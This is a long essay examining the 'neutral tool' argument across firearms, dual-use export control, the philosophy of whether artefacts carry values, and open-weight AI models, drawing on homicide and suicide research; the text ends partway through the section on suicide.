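# The neutral tool argument, from firearms and encryption to open-weight AI models

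## What the neutral tool argument claims

The neutral tool argument is that a tool has no moral character of its own, so blame and regulation should target its misuse rather than the tool. Its best-known short form is "Guns don't kill people, people kill people". People have made the same case for encryption software, 3D-printable gun designs, research on dangerous viruses and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Opponents of a ban on freely downloadable AI models have their own version, "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", which Scott Alexander quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* in August 2026. A month earlier, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and over a hundred other companies had signed an open letter in favour of such models.

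An AI model of the kind in dispute is a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model responds to what a user types or uploads. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on computers it controls and lets people use the model only through its own service, where it can watch for misuse, block requests and cut off accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest models this way. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone with suitable hardware can download it, run it unobserved and fine-tune it, which means training it further to add or remove behaviours. Alexander sees an attraction in this, because only an open-weight model can really belong to its user, and a danger, because anybody can retrain the model to hack even if its maker trained it not to.

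### Where the slogans come from

*Guns don’t kill people—people kill people*, Barry Popik's entry on the slogan in an online collection of American sayings, lists its earliest printing as an Associated Press story of 31 May 1959 about television Westerns and the boom in gun sales that came with them. The reporter quoted Fred A. Roff Jr., president of the Colt firearms company. The *Dictionary of Modern Proverbs* (2012), by Doyle, Mieder and Shapiro, also lists this quotation as its first record of the slogan, though the sentiment is older than the wording. Many people credit the slogan to the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main American gun-rights organisation. Its members did much to spread it, but according to Popik the NRA never officially adopted it.

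Roff was talking about safety. He had just told the reporter that his big concern was making sure guns reached only people who knew how to handle them. So when the slogan made its first known appearance, it accompanied a wish to limit who gets a gun, and most of its later users have opposed such limits.

The outlaw slogan is a little younger. Barry Popik's *When guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns* traces it to a bumper sticker of December 1967 and, two months later, a poster against compulsory gun registration in New York State. In July 1968 an advertisement in *The Sunday Oregonian* listed both slogans as separately numbered arguments against new federal gun laws. The advertiser was right to separate them, because the outlaw slogan is about who obeys the law while the other is about who does the killing, and either could be true if the other were false.

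### Five claims and a conclusion

Pulled apart in this way, the neutral tool argument contains five claims:

- Value claim: a made thing carries no values; only people do.
- Responsibility claim: the user, not the maker or seller, answers for misuse.
- Substitution claim: without this tool a wrongdoer would use another and do the same harm.
- Futility claim: restrictions bind only people who obey the law, so wrongdoers get the tool anyway.
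- Defence claim: wide access helps defenders at least as much as attackers.

The policy conclusion is that the law should punish misuse and leave the tool alone.

Few people who use the argument state all five claims. The original gun slogan expresses the value and responsibility claims, and listeners often hear the substitution claim too. Zimring and Hawkins (1990), in *Firearms and Assault*, treat substitution as one of the major arguments against gun control. According to this argument, firearms figure in two-thirds of homicides, but "human nature being what it is", killing would go on at the same rate without them. The AI slogan expresses the futility claim, and the people Alexander describes add the defence claim. They argue that bad people will get open-weight models regardless, and that good people can use the same models to protect themselves.

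The policy conclusion does not follow from the value and responsibility claims alone. In December 1963 a newspaper reader in Nebraska, whose letter Popik reprints, asked why, on the gun owners' reasoning, there should be any controls on the sale of "dope or poison", since these too do harm only when somebody misuses them. Most people accept that arsenic has no intentions and that the poisoner is the one who belongs in prison, but they still want the chemist to keep a register of sales. Deciding whom to punish after a crime does not settle what the law may do beforehand to make the crime less likely.

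The other three claims are about what a restriction would achieve, and some simple arithmetic shows how they fit together. Let N be the number of people who want to do harm with the tool, p the share of them whom a restriction keeps from getting it, h the average harm each does with the tool, and s the average harm each does with the next best substitute. Then:

harm prevented = N × p × (h − s)

Taken strictly, the futility claim means that p is zero, and the substitution claim means that h − s is zero. If either is exactly true, the restriction has no benefit. If both are only roughly true, the benefit can still be substantial. Suppose there are 100 would-be attackers, a restriction stops 30 of them from getting the tool, and each attacker kills an average of 0.5 people with the tool or 0.1 without it. The restriction saves 100 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 12 lives, even though 70 of the 100 still get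 the tool. "Only outlaws will have guns" fairly describes that outcome, but it isn't an argument against the restriction until someone weighs the restriction's drawbacks against the lives saved.

According to the defence claim, a restriction that works also takes the tool from people who would have protected themselves with it, and the law does net harm if they lose more than the attackers do. This claim doesn't depend on values or blame, so a person who cares only about results could ignore the value and responsibility claims. A person who thinks it unjust to burden the innocent because of what the guilty do might instead rely on the responsibility claim alone.

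### The kitchen knife

One can consistently accept the responsibility claim and reject the substitution claim. Suppose a man kills his neighbour with a kitchen knife in a quarrel. Nearly everyone will hold the man responsible and nobody will blame the knife's maker, so the responsibility claim holds. But if the neighbour would have survived a beating, the man would not have done the same harm with his fists, and the substitution claim is false here.

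Conversely, suppose a shopkeeper sells a knife to a customer who says he is going to kill his neighbour, and who has a hammer at home that would do just as well. The substitution claim is true here, since refusing the sale would not have saved the neighbour, but most people would still think the shopkeeper shares the blame.

The futility claim is about as strong as it can be for kitchen knives, because nearly every household already owns several. The defence claim is weak, since hardly anyone relies on a bread knife for protection. But the obvious reason there is no movement to ban bread knives is that people need to cut bread. None of the five claims mentions ordinary usefulness, though it probably does more than any of them to keep harmless-looking tools on sale. When an advocate moves from knives to another tool, it is worth checking whether that tool is similarly useful in everyday life.

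The ethicist David DeCosse takes a divided position of this kind on guns. In *Time to Re-Think a Bad Slogan*, he concedes that a man who commits a mass shooting chooses to do so and that the gun does not do the killing itself. He adds that nobody says otherwise, but he still rejects the slogan.

### What would count as evidence

The claims are independent, so proving one does not prove the next, and they need different kinds of proof. The value claim is conceptual. Crime statistics cannot settle it, because the two sides can agree on everything guns and knives do and still disagree about what it would mean for an object to carry a value. The responsibility claim is partly moral and partly legal. American courts have had to decide when a gun maker shares liability for a buyer's crime. People use image models to make sexual pictures of others without their consent, which raises a similar question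 about software.

Substitution, futility and defence are empirical claims, at least in principle. Firearms offer the best test of substitution because researchers can compare attacks with guns to attacks with other weapons. Printable guns test futility because the item to be controlled is a file, which is easy to copy. Encryption is also relevant to futility, and even more to defence, because the same mathematics protects a bank's customers and a blackmailer's messages. AI models that can find flaws in software are the most current test of the defence claim, since attackers and defenders run the same model.

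The policy conclusion, "punish misuse", needs its own evidence, because it is a good rule only where the authorities can find the misuser and the prospect of punishment would have deterred them. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, a comparison of nuclear, biological and information technology, casts doubt on both conditions for biological and computer attacks. Investigators have trouble identifying the source of such attacks, which weakens deterrence, and attacking is generally easier than defending. Biology is the strongest challenge to the conclusion, because governments control some biological materials before anyone has misused them.

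### Dual use

Much of the writing on these cases uses the term "dual use", which has two meanings. In export law, a dual-use item has both civilian and military uses. The broader sense, common in biology and now in AI, covers anything with both beneficial and harmful uses.

Accounts of the origin of the term "dual-use" differ. MIT's *Dual-Use Readiness Model* traces it to nuclear materials that, after the Second World War, could be used in either weapons or power stations. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, credit the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research office of the US Congress, with coining it in the 1990s. That date is too late, because OTA's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979) already uses the term for exports to the communist countries. By 1982, according to the National Academies, CoCom, the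 body through which Western governments coordinated their export controls, had a dual-use list separate from its lists for munitions and atomic energy, and most of the trade matters it considered concerned the dual-use list. Reppy, in *Managing Dual-Use Technology in an Age of Uncertainty*, calls the concept "rooted in the dichotomies of the Cold War". Whoever used the term first, it became established through export control.

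The broader meaning came from biology. A contributor to Issues in Science and Technology's *Limits of Dual Use* (2018) dates it to 2001, after Australian researchers had accidentally made a lethal form of mousepox, a virus of mice. The same contributor points out that military usefulness and harmfulness do not always go together. A drug that relieves soldiers of post-traumatic stress has a military use and does good, while a virus that kills everyone it infects is dangerous but makes a poor weapon because an army could not control it after release.

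AI researchers adopted both meanings. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives the military definition and then, in brackets, the broader one. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used the term "dual-use foundation models" for AI models that could pose serious risks to security or public health, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build biological or chemical weapons. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) used the order's wording because there was no standard definition.

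"Dual use" does not mean "neutral". The label records that a thing has both good and bad uses, but not their proportions or how much harm the worse use can do. It is also broad, and OTA remarked in 1979 that dual-use technology meant "virtually all high technology". Nor does the label by itself support leaving a technology unregulated. Gun-rights advocates argue that the law should leave an object alone because it can serve both good and bad ends, while export officials put objects on a control list for the same reason. *Unmasking the term dual use in EU spyware export control* describes how people have historically used the label both to justify trade in risky technologies and to flag their risks.

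### Design choices

"Leave the tool alone" also leaves out the maker, whose design choices change which uses are easy, hard or impossible. For example, a knife maker can round off the point of a kitchen knife so that it still chops onions as well as before but is much worse for stabbing.

Righetti and Boulanin list choices of this kind for robots and their software. A maker can release a version with reduced functions, or fit geofencing, which stops a machine from operating outside set boundaries. It can release the work in stages and watch for misuse between them, as OpenAI did with its early language models, or give access only to people it has vetted. It can also write prohibitions into the licence, as Boston Dynamics does by forbidding customers to arm its general-purpose robots. The futility claim applies more strongly to some of these measures than to others. A licence term restrains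 only customers who respect it, while a geofence also restrains those who don't, until one of them works out how to remove it. How long a safeguard withstands attempts to remove it therefore matters as much as whether the maker fitted one. For an AI developer, publishing the weights is also a design choice, and it affects all the others because anyone who has the weights can try to undo them.

Regulators can change a product's design without restricting its users. Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology, gives the example of the refrigerator in *On Guns and other Devices*. Scientists found that the gas inside it damaged the ozone layer, and governments agreed a treaty that required manufacturers to use a different one. No household had misused its refrigerator, so there was nobody to punish, and people could still keep their food cold. Feenberg concludes that the choice of gas had looked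 purely technical but was also a social choice. Joseph Pitt, a philosopher who defends neutrality, would say that the values belonged to the people who chose the gas.

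## Whether a made thing can carry values

Pitt's reply about the refrigerator gas follows from a broader thesis, set out in a 2014 paper named after the gun slogan, that technological artefacts (physical things made to perform some function) do not contain values at all. This is the strictest form of the value claim. Most philosophers of technology reject it, but many other people treat it as obvious. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels 2023) gives the example of Noam Chomsky, who reportedly said that a hammer doesn't care whether its user builds a house or crushes a skull.

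The philosophers' views are easier to compare on a single case, in which two pistols are identical except that one has a fingerprint lock that blocks the trigger for everyone but the owner. The other fires for anyone who picks it up, including a burglar or a four-year-old. We assume for now that the lock always works.

### Pitt's challenge

Pitt defines a value as an endorsement of some preferred state of affairs, by a person or a group, that motivates action. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, sets out Pitt's argument in three steps:

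1. An artefact embodies values in a non-trivial sense only if people can identify those values empirically from the artefact.
2. Nobody can identify values empirically from an artefact.
3. So artefacts either embody no values or embody them only in a trivial sense.

To support step 2, Pitt imagines an engineer's drawing of a road bridge and asks the reader to point to the value. One number gives the height of the bridge above the road. The drawing has other numbers too, such as the depth of the roadbed, and nothing marks one of them as moral and the rest as merely technical. Pitt then asks where the values are in the finished bridge, which consists of bricks, stones and pavement: "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?"

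Pitt adds that people see different values in the same object. At Virginia Tech, the university president may see the football stadium as a source of prestige, while a player may see it as a step towards a professional career. This makes it hard to say whose value the stadium contains, if it contains one at all.

The "trivial sense" in step 3 covers the judgments that go into any design. Suppose engineers can cast a concrete ceiling by a proven method or by a cheaper new one. They have to decide how much evidence of safety is enough, and their answer depends on how they weigh safety against cost. Pitt accepts that the ceiling reflects this weighing, but he doesn't consider this a discovery about technology, because all human decisions involve such judgments.

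Pitt would treat the two pistols the same way. The lock consists of a sensor, a battery and a steel bolt, and none of these parts contains any concern for children. Its designer may well have cared about children, but that concern belongs to the designer rather than the lock.

Pitt also worries that people who deny that tools are neutral will blame machines for their own choices. Miller answers that people can abuse either position, since arms companies and dealers escape blame by calling their products neutral tools. Miller cites Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who claimed at the Nuremberg trials that he had dealt only with the technical side of buildings and left politics to others.

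### What "neutral" can mean

Heyndels distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the neutrality thesis. In the strong version, which Pitt defends, artefacts cannot embody moral values. Because this claim covers every possible artefact, a single counterexample would refute it, even an imaginary one. In the weak version, artefacts can embody values, but the values always conflict and cancel out. Heyndels doubts that anyone could add up these values, or that the total would always be zero.

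People who defend pistols by saying that a pistol can save a life as well as take one are closer to the weak version, because they need the good and the bad to balance and Pitt does not. Critics of neutrality have a similar problem. They can refute the strong version with one well-chosen example, such as a gas chamber, but that proves nothing about hammers or pistols.

### The bridges and the gunman

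The most famous counterexample comes from *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, a 1980 essay by the political theorist Langdon Winner. Robert Moses, the official behind many of New York's twentieth-century roads and parks, built some two hundred unusually low overpasses on Long Island. According to Winner, Moses deliberately built them low so that buses, and the poor and black New Yorkers who rode them, could not use the roads to the beaches. If so, the overpasses had the effect of a discriminatory law, and that effect continued after public opinion had turned against segregation. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway later made a similar claim, that cryptography rearranges power.

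The story may not be true. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced it to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, which relied on interviews with an engineer who had worked for Moses and with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who spoke to Caro almost half a century after the event. Joerges calls the story counterfactual and describes how it changed as scholars retold it, until one had made Moses an architect and the parkways Autobahnen. According to *Robert Moses and the saga of the racist parkway bridges*, a Washington Post article, Joerges accepts that Moses was a "structural racist" but argues that all parkways of the period had low bridges. Winner has stood by the story, and his preface to the second edition of *The Whale and the Reactor* cites Koppelman again for the claim that Moses acted deliberately.

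Whether Moses meant the low bridges to keep buses out hardly matters for the strong version of neutrality, as Heyndels notes, because an invented planner would be as good a counterexample as a real one. It matters more to anyone who wants to know what designers do. If all parkways had low bridges, the height of these ones is poor evidence of what Moses intended. A tall bus would still have hit them, so the effect in Winner's example can be real even if Moses did not intend it.

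Winner's approach does suit the pistols. Whoever reaches the drawer first can use the plain pistol, but only the owner can use the locked one. The lock's designer has settled a question about power within the household that a safe-storage law could also try to settle, though less reliably.

The French sociologist Bruno Latour put less weight on what designers intend. In *On Technical Mediation* (1994), he rejected both the slogan that people, not guns, do the killing and the opposite view that a gun turns a good citizen into a killer. He argued that a person holding a gun is a new combined agent, with abilities and aims that neither had alone. Reid, whose book applies the philosophy of technology to gun reform, quotes Latour's summary, "You are different with a gun in your hand". A man who only meant to frighten or hurt someone may end up shooting them because he has a pistol. FutureLearn,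 an online course provider, explains the idea with Latour's example of the speed bump. Drivers who wouldn't slow down to protect pedestrians will slow down to protect their suspension, so the bump changes their goal as well as their speed.

On this view, the lock changes which combinations of person and pistol are possible. A four-year-old can shoot and kill someone with the plain pistol but not with the locked one, while both pistols work the same way for the owner.

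Miller has doubts about arguments that rest on what it is like to hold a gun. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who argues similarly to Latour, holds that a gun makes the person carrying it a potential gunman. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years of military service in a non-combat role, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx, wrote that carrying a gun as a teenager was like becoming a superhero, and he was sure he would eventually have pulled the trigger. Both reports may be accurate, but if people react so differently, "you are different with a gun" is a claim about how many people change and by how much, and philosophers can't settle it by describing their own experience. The idea of a combined agent also doesn't help a court decide whom to punish, and Verbeek says it does not reduce the importance of human responsibility.

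### Intentions and affordances

*Can technology embody values?* (Kroes and van de Poel, 2014) proposes two conditions for an artefact to embody a value. Its designers must have designed it for that value, and the properties they gave it must be capable of serving the value. The paper's example is a sea dike. Engineers design dikes to keep people safe from floods, and a sound dike can do so, so it embodies safety. A kitchen knife may help to keep someone healthy by cutting vegetables, but it doesn't embody health, because its designer designed it for cutting, not for health.

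By this test, the locked pistol embodies safety, at least with respect to its lock. A lock that never worked would fail the second condition, even if its designer meant it to make the pistol safer. A plain pistol whose trigger was unintentionally too stiff for a child to pull would fail the first, even if it kept just as many children alive.

The philosopher Michael Klenk has raised objections like the following to the view that a designer's intentions fix an artefact's values. If they did, the values could not change when people found new uses for the artefact. The values would also be hard to discover, because many different intentions can lead to the same design. Someone could even copy an artefact exactly but for a different purpose, and the two identical objects would then embody different values.

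Klenk's alternative relies on affordances. The psychologist James Gibson coined this term for what an object makes possible for a particular creature, as a chair affords sitting to an adult but perhaps not to a baby. An affordance depends on the user and the circumstances as well as the object, but it exists whether or not anyone uses it. According to Klenk, an artefact embodies a positive value if it gives some group of people, under certain conditions, an ability there is reason to welcome, and a negative value if there is reason to oppose that ability. Klenk's example is the AK-47 rifle, which on this account is morally bad because it makes killing easy. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, also prefers affordances to designed properties, and Reid uses them to argue that guns are not neutral.

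On this account, the pistols differ in their affordances. Anyone strong enough to pull the trigger can kill with the plain one, while only the owner can kill with the locked one. If burglars learn to remove the lock in two minutes, the pistol's affordances change, and its values change with them, even though nobody has redesigned it and the designer's intentions haven't changed.

The account's weakness is that almost everything affords almost everything to some degree. Klenk discusses a comic film in which a murderer takes years to kill with a spoon. A spoon therefore affords killing, and it differs from a rifle only in how easily and how often people can kill with it. A pistol also affords self-defence, which many people welcome, and Klenk's definition contains no rule for combining good and bad affordances.

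Heyndels repairs the account based on intentions differently, by counting the purposes of later users as well as the original designer's. By most accounts Alfred Nobel did not mean dynamite for killing people, but people have used it for that, and that use helps explain why manufacturers kept making it. An artefact can therefore come to embody a different value if most of its users put it to a morally different purpose.

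### Looking for the value

None of this yet meets Pitt's demand to be shown the value. Miller attacks both premises of Pitt's argument, the first by arguing that a value can be present without anyone noticing it. City benches with high bars between the seats stop homeless people from lying down, and they work partly because most passers-by never ask what the bars are for. Heyndels replies, correctly, that this only shows the value is hard to identify. Pitt's premise requires that somebody, such as a historian or an engineer, could identify the value, and somebody evidently has identified the one in the benches.

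Miller challenges the second premise with a test. An artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, if certain physical features are necessary to perform that function well, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. The fingerprint lock passes easily. Keeping other people from firing the pistol is a value-laden function, and the lock needs its sensor and bolt to do it. Neither part makes the pistol more accurate or cheaper to produce, so it is hard to think of another reason for including them. The low bridges might fail the test if, as Joerges argues, such bridges were normal for parkways.

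Heyndels doesn't think this would move Pitt, who could still call the metal itself indifferent. In Heyndels's view, Pitt's mistake is the earlier assumption that an artefact is merely a physical object. A physicist could record the mass, shape and position of every part of the lock without recording what it is for. A lock that opens for everybody is a bad lock, but nothing is wrong with it as a piece of steel. To say that it has malfunctioned, one has to mention its purpose. Historians routinely use letters, patents and plans to find out what things are for. Joerges and Winner disagree about Moses's purpose, but both treat it as something that evidence could reveal.

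Functions need not be intentional either. Miller describes a Hewlett-Packard camera that, in a widely watched 2009 video, tracked a white woman's face but not a black man's. Heyndels would say that such a camera goes against the value of fairness even if nobody intended this, because it contributes to a wider pattern of inequality, and researchers can document that contribution with data.

Heyndels shows that Pitt's description of artefacts leaves out too much, but the step from functions to values is weaker. Pitt could agree that the lock's function is to protect children, that documents prove it and that the lock succeeds, and still say that the value belongs to the designer who gave it that function. Heyndels nearly concedes this by writing that the values in artefacts derive from human intentional action or culpable unawareness, and that people remain the proper targets of blame. The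 two sides then disagree only about whether to say that the pistol has the value or that it has the effects of somebody's value.

Miller's best reason for the first way of speaking is that artefacts last. The lock will keep blocking strangers even if its designer changes their mind or dies. The New York subway shows how hard design decisions can be to reverse. Its builders could have planned it for disabled passengers, but the city would now have to dig up much of it and move the surrounding water, power and communications lines to make it fully accessible. Pitt overlooks this when comparing design decisions with other human decisions, many of which are easier to undo.

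### Morrow on what tools make cheaper

Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, rejects neutrality without claiming that objects contain values. Morrow defines neutrality in terms of blame. Technology is neutral if a new invention can do harm on balance only when its users have "vicious" preferences or act in ignorance, and a parallel clause covers good effects. A vicious preference is one that people deserve condemnation merely for having, such as a wish to hurt the innocent. Morrow calls all other preferences "minimally decent", including ordinary selfishness and impatience. The definition is generous to defenders of neutrality, since even the Nazi gas chambers could count as neutral because nobody would have built them without vicious people.

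Morrow then borrows a model from economics. An invention lowers the cost of reaching some goal, where "cost" includes time, effort and emotional strain as well as money. People tend to do more of what has become cheaper relative to their other options. Morrow's example is Iris, a theatre lover who lives three hours from New York. She prefers Broadway shows to the local theatre but dislikes the journey. She chooses Broadway only if

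value of Broadway − (cost per hour × hours of travel) > value of the local show

Suppose she values Broadway at 10 and the local show at 6, and each hour of travel subtracts 1 from a show's value. With six hours of travel, Broadway is worth 10 − 6 = 4, so she chooses the local show. A fast train then cuts the round trip to two hours, which makes Broadway worth 8, so she goes. Her tastes haven't changed and the train hasn't forced her to do anything, but someone who knew her tastes could have predicted the change.

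The same mechanism can lead decent people to do harm. Overfishing a large fishery is difficult with traditional methods and easy with industrial equipment. Once enough boats take more than their share, a crew that holds back loses income without saving the fish, so each crew has a reason to keep going until everyone is worse off. Morrow uses television to illustrate a different problem. It makes a pleasant evening at home very easy to have, and people who give too much weight to immediate rewards stop learning instruments or going to community meetings, which would have done them more good in the long run.

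A defender of neutrality can answer that greed and impatience are vices, so the users are still to blame. Morrow replies that morality does not demand constant sacrifice, especially when one person's sacrifice would achieve almost nothing. Morrow also argues that nearly everyone has these failings, so blaming users for the result is like blaming an insecticide's victims for being vulnerable to poison. A commentary on Morrow published by IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, expresses some doubt, because a fisherman who understands the problem and overfishes anyway seems to deserve some of the blame. It adds that cheaper technology can also push people towards good behaviour, for example by making fishing quotas easier to monitor.

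The fishing and television cases are some way from crime, where the user often does mean harm. Morrow suggests an extension for people with mixed motives, who are tempted to do wrong but have a conscience that holds them back. Such a person does wrong if

gain − cost − pull of conscience > 0

Suppose a teenager in a rage at a neighbour has a gain of 10 from shooting and a conscience of 6. Using a plain pistol takes 3 in effort and delay, so the total is 10 − 3 − 6 = 1, and the teenager shoots. If getting past a lock would raise the effort and delay to 8, the total is −4, and the teenager does not shoot. The teenager is guilty in the first case, so the responsibility claim still holds, but the neighbour's life depended on the lock. For the owner, the effort and delay are 3 with either pistol, so in this model the lock prevents none of the owner's own crimes, nor the owner's suicide.

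The substitution claim applies if a knife is at hand and using it would take the teenager an effort of only 2. The teenager will then attack whether or not the pistol has a lock, so the lock's benefit depends on how much less deadly a knife is than a pistol.

Morrow's definition of neutrality has a gap because it excludes harm done in ignorance. If a four-year-old fires a pistol without a lock and someone dies, the child acted in ignorance, so the death does not count against the pistol's neutrality. The IEET commentary objects that this exclusion makes neutrality too easy to establish. The objection is fair, since a lock would have prevented the death whether or not we call the pistol neutral.

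### What the dispute settles for policy

Whether a made thing can carry values does not by itself decide what the law should do. Pitt could consistently vote for a law requiring locks on all new pistols, and Miller could vote against it because the locks were unreliable.

Miller argues that the dispute has practical consequences. If gas chambers for mass killing embody evil, nobody should build them, even in an emergency. If they are neutral, Miller says, they must have good uses as well as bad ones, and engineers would have to weigh the two. But Pitt's thesis doesn't imply this, because an object can be free of values in Pitt's sense even if every likely use of it is an atrocity. Expecting an atrocity is reason enough not to build it.

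Morrow is more cautious and says that rejecting neutrality does not by itself justify public control of research. It is very hard to predict an invention's effects over decades, and inventors might give up useful work if society punished them for misuse they could not have foreseen. But Morrow thinks it is often easier to predict which of several designs for the same thing will have better effects. Suppose a website publishes the records of political candidates. If only experts can understand it, it will mostly help well-funded interest groups, while a clear version will also help ordinary voters. A pistol with a lock can be compared with one without a lock in the same way.

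Even Pitt accepts that engineers' decisions reflect what they value, so a maker cannot claim that a product's neutrality puts its design beyond question. To check whether the pistol carries values, an investigator using Kroes and van de Poel's test would read the maker's design documents, while one using Klenk's would hand the pistol to people who are not its owner and measure how long they took to fire it.

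The remaining questions are empirical. A legislator considering the lock needs to know how many shootings are by someone other than the gun's owner, how often the lock fails when the owner is in danger, and how long it holds up against a thief with tools. Morrow's model also gives a reason to check whether the lock leads more people to buy guns. A lock makes it less risky to keep a pistol in a house with children, so some parents who would never have bought one without a lock may buy one with it. The lock would still protect their children from the pistol, but more people would have a gun at home when they are in despair or a rage.

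## Firearms: whether the weapon changes the outcome

When someone in a rage or in despair has a gun within reach, the gun causes an additional death only if that person would have done less harm without it. The criminologist Marvin Wolfgang gave a classic statement of the substitution claim in 1958, after studying homicides in Philadelphia. He thought that taking away the gun would save few of the people who are shot dead, because the offender "would select some other weapon to achieve the same destructive goal".

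The rival view is that weapons have an instrumentality effect, meaning that the power of the weapon changes the chance that the victim dies, whatever the attacker intended. *Firearms and Violence* reports that American attackers used guns in 28% of serious violent crimes but in 71.5% of homicides, and the Bureau of Justice Statistics (2024) puts the homicide share at 80% for 2018 to 2022. Figures like these cannot decide between the two views, because guns would turn up in more killings if they were deadlier, but also if people who had already decided to kill preferred them.

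### Knives and guns in Chicago

In *Is Gun Control Likely To Reduce Violent Killings?* (1968), Zimring tried to separate these explanations using Chicago police records from 1965 to 1967. Of 16,518 knife attacks, 391 (2.4%) were fatal, compared with 777 (12.2%) of 6,360 gun attacks. Gun attacks were therefore fatal about five times as often. Zimring chose knives for the comparison because they were the most likely replacement for guns, since hardly anyone in Chicago killed with poison or explosives.

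A follower of Wolfgang could reply that the knife attackers were not trying as hard to kill, but Zimring doubted that most killers, with guns or knives, had a fixed intention. In 1967, 82% of the city's homicides grew out of quarrels, and in 54% of cases the police noted that the killer, the victim or both had been drinking. About 70% of those killed in gun attacks had only one gunshot wound, although most guns hold several rounds. Many of the killers seem to have stopped once they had won the fight, and whether the victim died was partly luck.

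Zimring also compared where the wounds were in 366 knife attacks and 247 gun attacks over four weeks in late 1967. He found a wound to the head, neck, shoulders, back, chest or abdomen in 70% of the knife attacks and 56% of the gun attacks, whereas less serious knife attackers should have struck more often at arms and legs. He then counted every gun attack as serious, but only those knife attacks that left a puncture wound in a vital area. This strongly favoured the view that the weapon makes no difference, but guns still killed two and a half times as often.

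This test has a weakness, because a person with a knife is at arm's length and can hardly miss, while some of the gunshot wounds to the leg probably came from shots aimed at the chest. Zimring answered that a gunman who misses can fire again.

If the 6,360 gun attacks had been only as deadly as the knife attacks, they would have killed about 150 people rather than 777. Zimring declined to predict that large a drop, because some of the killers were determined enough that they would have killed with a knife. He concluded only that the effect of eliminating guns looked "quite substantial".

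In one of several replies from gun-rights writers, the libertarian magazine Reason (1977) suggested that Americans may be worse with knives for purely cultural reasons, and that attackers are more capable in countries where the knife is still the preferred weapon. If so, people deprived of guns might learn to stab better, though knife attacks would have to become five times as deadly to match gun attacks.

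A better objection concerns laws that ban only handguns. GunCite, a gun-rights website, uses a survey of about 2,000 imprisoned felons to dispute that such a ban would save lives. People who can't get a handgun may switch to a rifle or shotgun rather than a knife, and rifles and shotguns are often deadlier than pistols. In the formula for harm prevented, N × p × (h − s), s would then be greater than h for the people who switched, and the ban could increase deaths. Zimring's comparison supports removing guns in general, which is much harder for a legislature to do.

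GunCite also objects that most murderers have criminal records and violent histories, and are not ordinary citizens who lose their tempers. This may well be true, but a man with a long record can still start a fight without having decided to kill.

### Calibre in Boston

Choosing a gun over a knife may reveal a good deal about what an attacker wants. The choice between a small pistol and a larger one probably reveals less, particularly if the attacker uses whatever gun is available. Braga and Cook therefore compared shootings by caliber in *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury* (2018), as Zimring had done in a second study in 1972.

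Boston police recorded 221 gun homicides and 1,012 non-fatal criminal shootings from 2010 to 2014. Braga and Cook examined nearly all the homicides and a random sample of about 300 survivors. Police knew the gun's calibre, roughly the width of its bullet, in 367 of these cases. Compared with small-calibre guns (.22, .25 and .32), the odds that the victim died were 2.3 times as high with medium-calibre guns such as the 9 mm, and 4.5 times as high with large-calibre guns such as the .45. Odds can make a difference sound bigger than it is. Scaling the raw counts up from the sample to all the shootings implies that about 12% of victims shot with small-calibre guns died, compared with 16% for medium-calibre guns and 29% for large-calibre guns.

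Braga and Cook then estimated how many gun homicides would have occurred if every shooter had used a small-calibre gun and nothing else had changed. After adjusting for the victim's characteristics, the district and whether the shooting was indoors, they estimated 39.5% fewer gun homicides, or about 87 fewer than the actual 221. Without these adjustments, the estimated reduction is about 35%.

Most of these shootings involved gangs or drugs, and the victims, whether they died or survived, averaged about twelve previous court arraignments. The instrumentality effect therefore doesn't seem limited to drunken quarrels between friends. In Reuters' *High caliber guns more deadly* (2018), Braga accepted that people kill people and that their intent matters, but said the type of weapon also matters greatly.

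The main doubt about the estimate is that determined or skilful killers may choose bigger guns. If they do, some of the deaths that Braga and Cook attribute to calibre are really due to the shooter. They found no statistically significant connection between calibre and the motive, the number of shots, or the number and position of the wounds, but with 344 usable cases they could easily have missed a real one. In one of their models, the odds that the gun was large rather than small were about twice as high when the worst wound was to the head or neck as when it was to a limb, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no difference or one considerably larger than double.

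Experts disagree widely about substitution. Braga and Cook cite a survey by RAND, a research organisation, which asked gun-policy experts what would happen if a law prevented some gun homicides. The median estimate among experts who favoured looser laws was that 90% of the victims would die by other means, compared with 20% among those who favoured stricter laws.

If the Boston estimate is even roughly right, the 90% figure is hard to believe. Switching to smaller guns would save about four victims in ten. If switching to knives saved only one in ten, knives would have to be deadlier than small pistols. Anyone defending the 90% figure has to argue that calibre mostly reflects the shooter's determination, or that people without guns would carry out more attacks.

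Gun makers also choose the calibre. A law limiting calibre would not stop anyone from owning a gun. Shooters might respond by firing more rounds, which Braga and Cook's estimate does not account for.

### Suicide in California

About 24,400 Americans killed themselves with guns in 2018. A policy of punishing misuse cannot apply to these deaths, because the user is also the victim. The substitution claim is especially important here because many people assume that anyone who wants to die will find a way without a gun.

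*Handgun Ownership and Suicide in California* (Studdert, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) linked the state's voter rolls to its records of handgun sales and deaths. The study followed 26.3 million adults with no earlier recorded handgun purchase for up to twelve years, during which 676,425 of them acquired one. Men who owned handguns died by suicide at 3.3 times the rate of men who did not, and women who owned them at 7.2 times the rate of other women. For suicide by gun alone, the ratios were 7.8 for men and 35 for women.

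Men who owned handguns had 44 gun suicides per 100,000 a year, compared with 6 among other men. They had fewer suicides by other methods, 5.7 per 100,000 a year compared with 8.9. Even if that entire difference of 3.2 came from men who used a gun instead of another method, it would account for less than a tenth of the 38 additional gun suicides. Either the guns made most of the remaining deaths possible, or the men who bought handguns were much more suicidal from the start.

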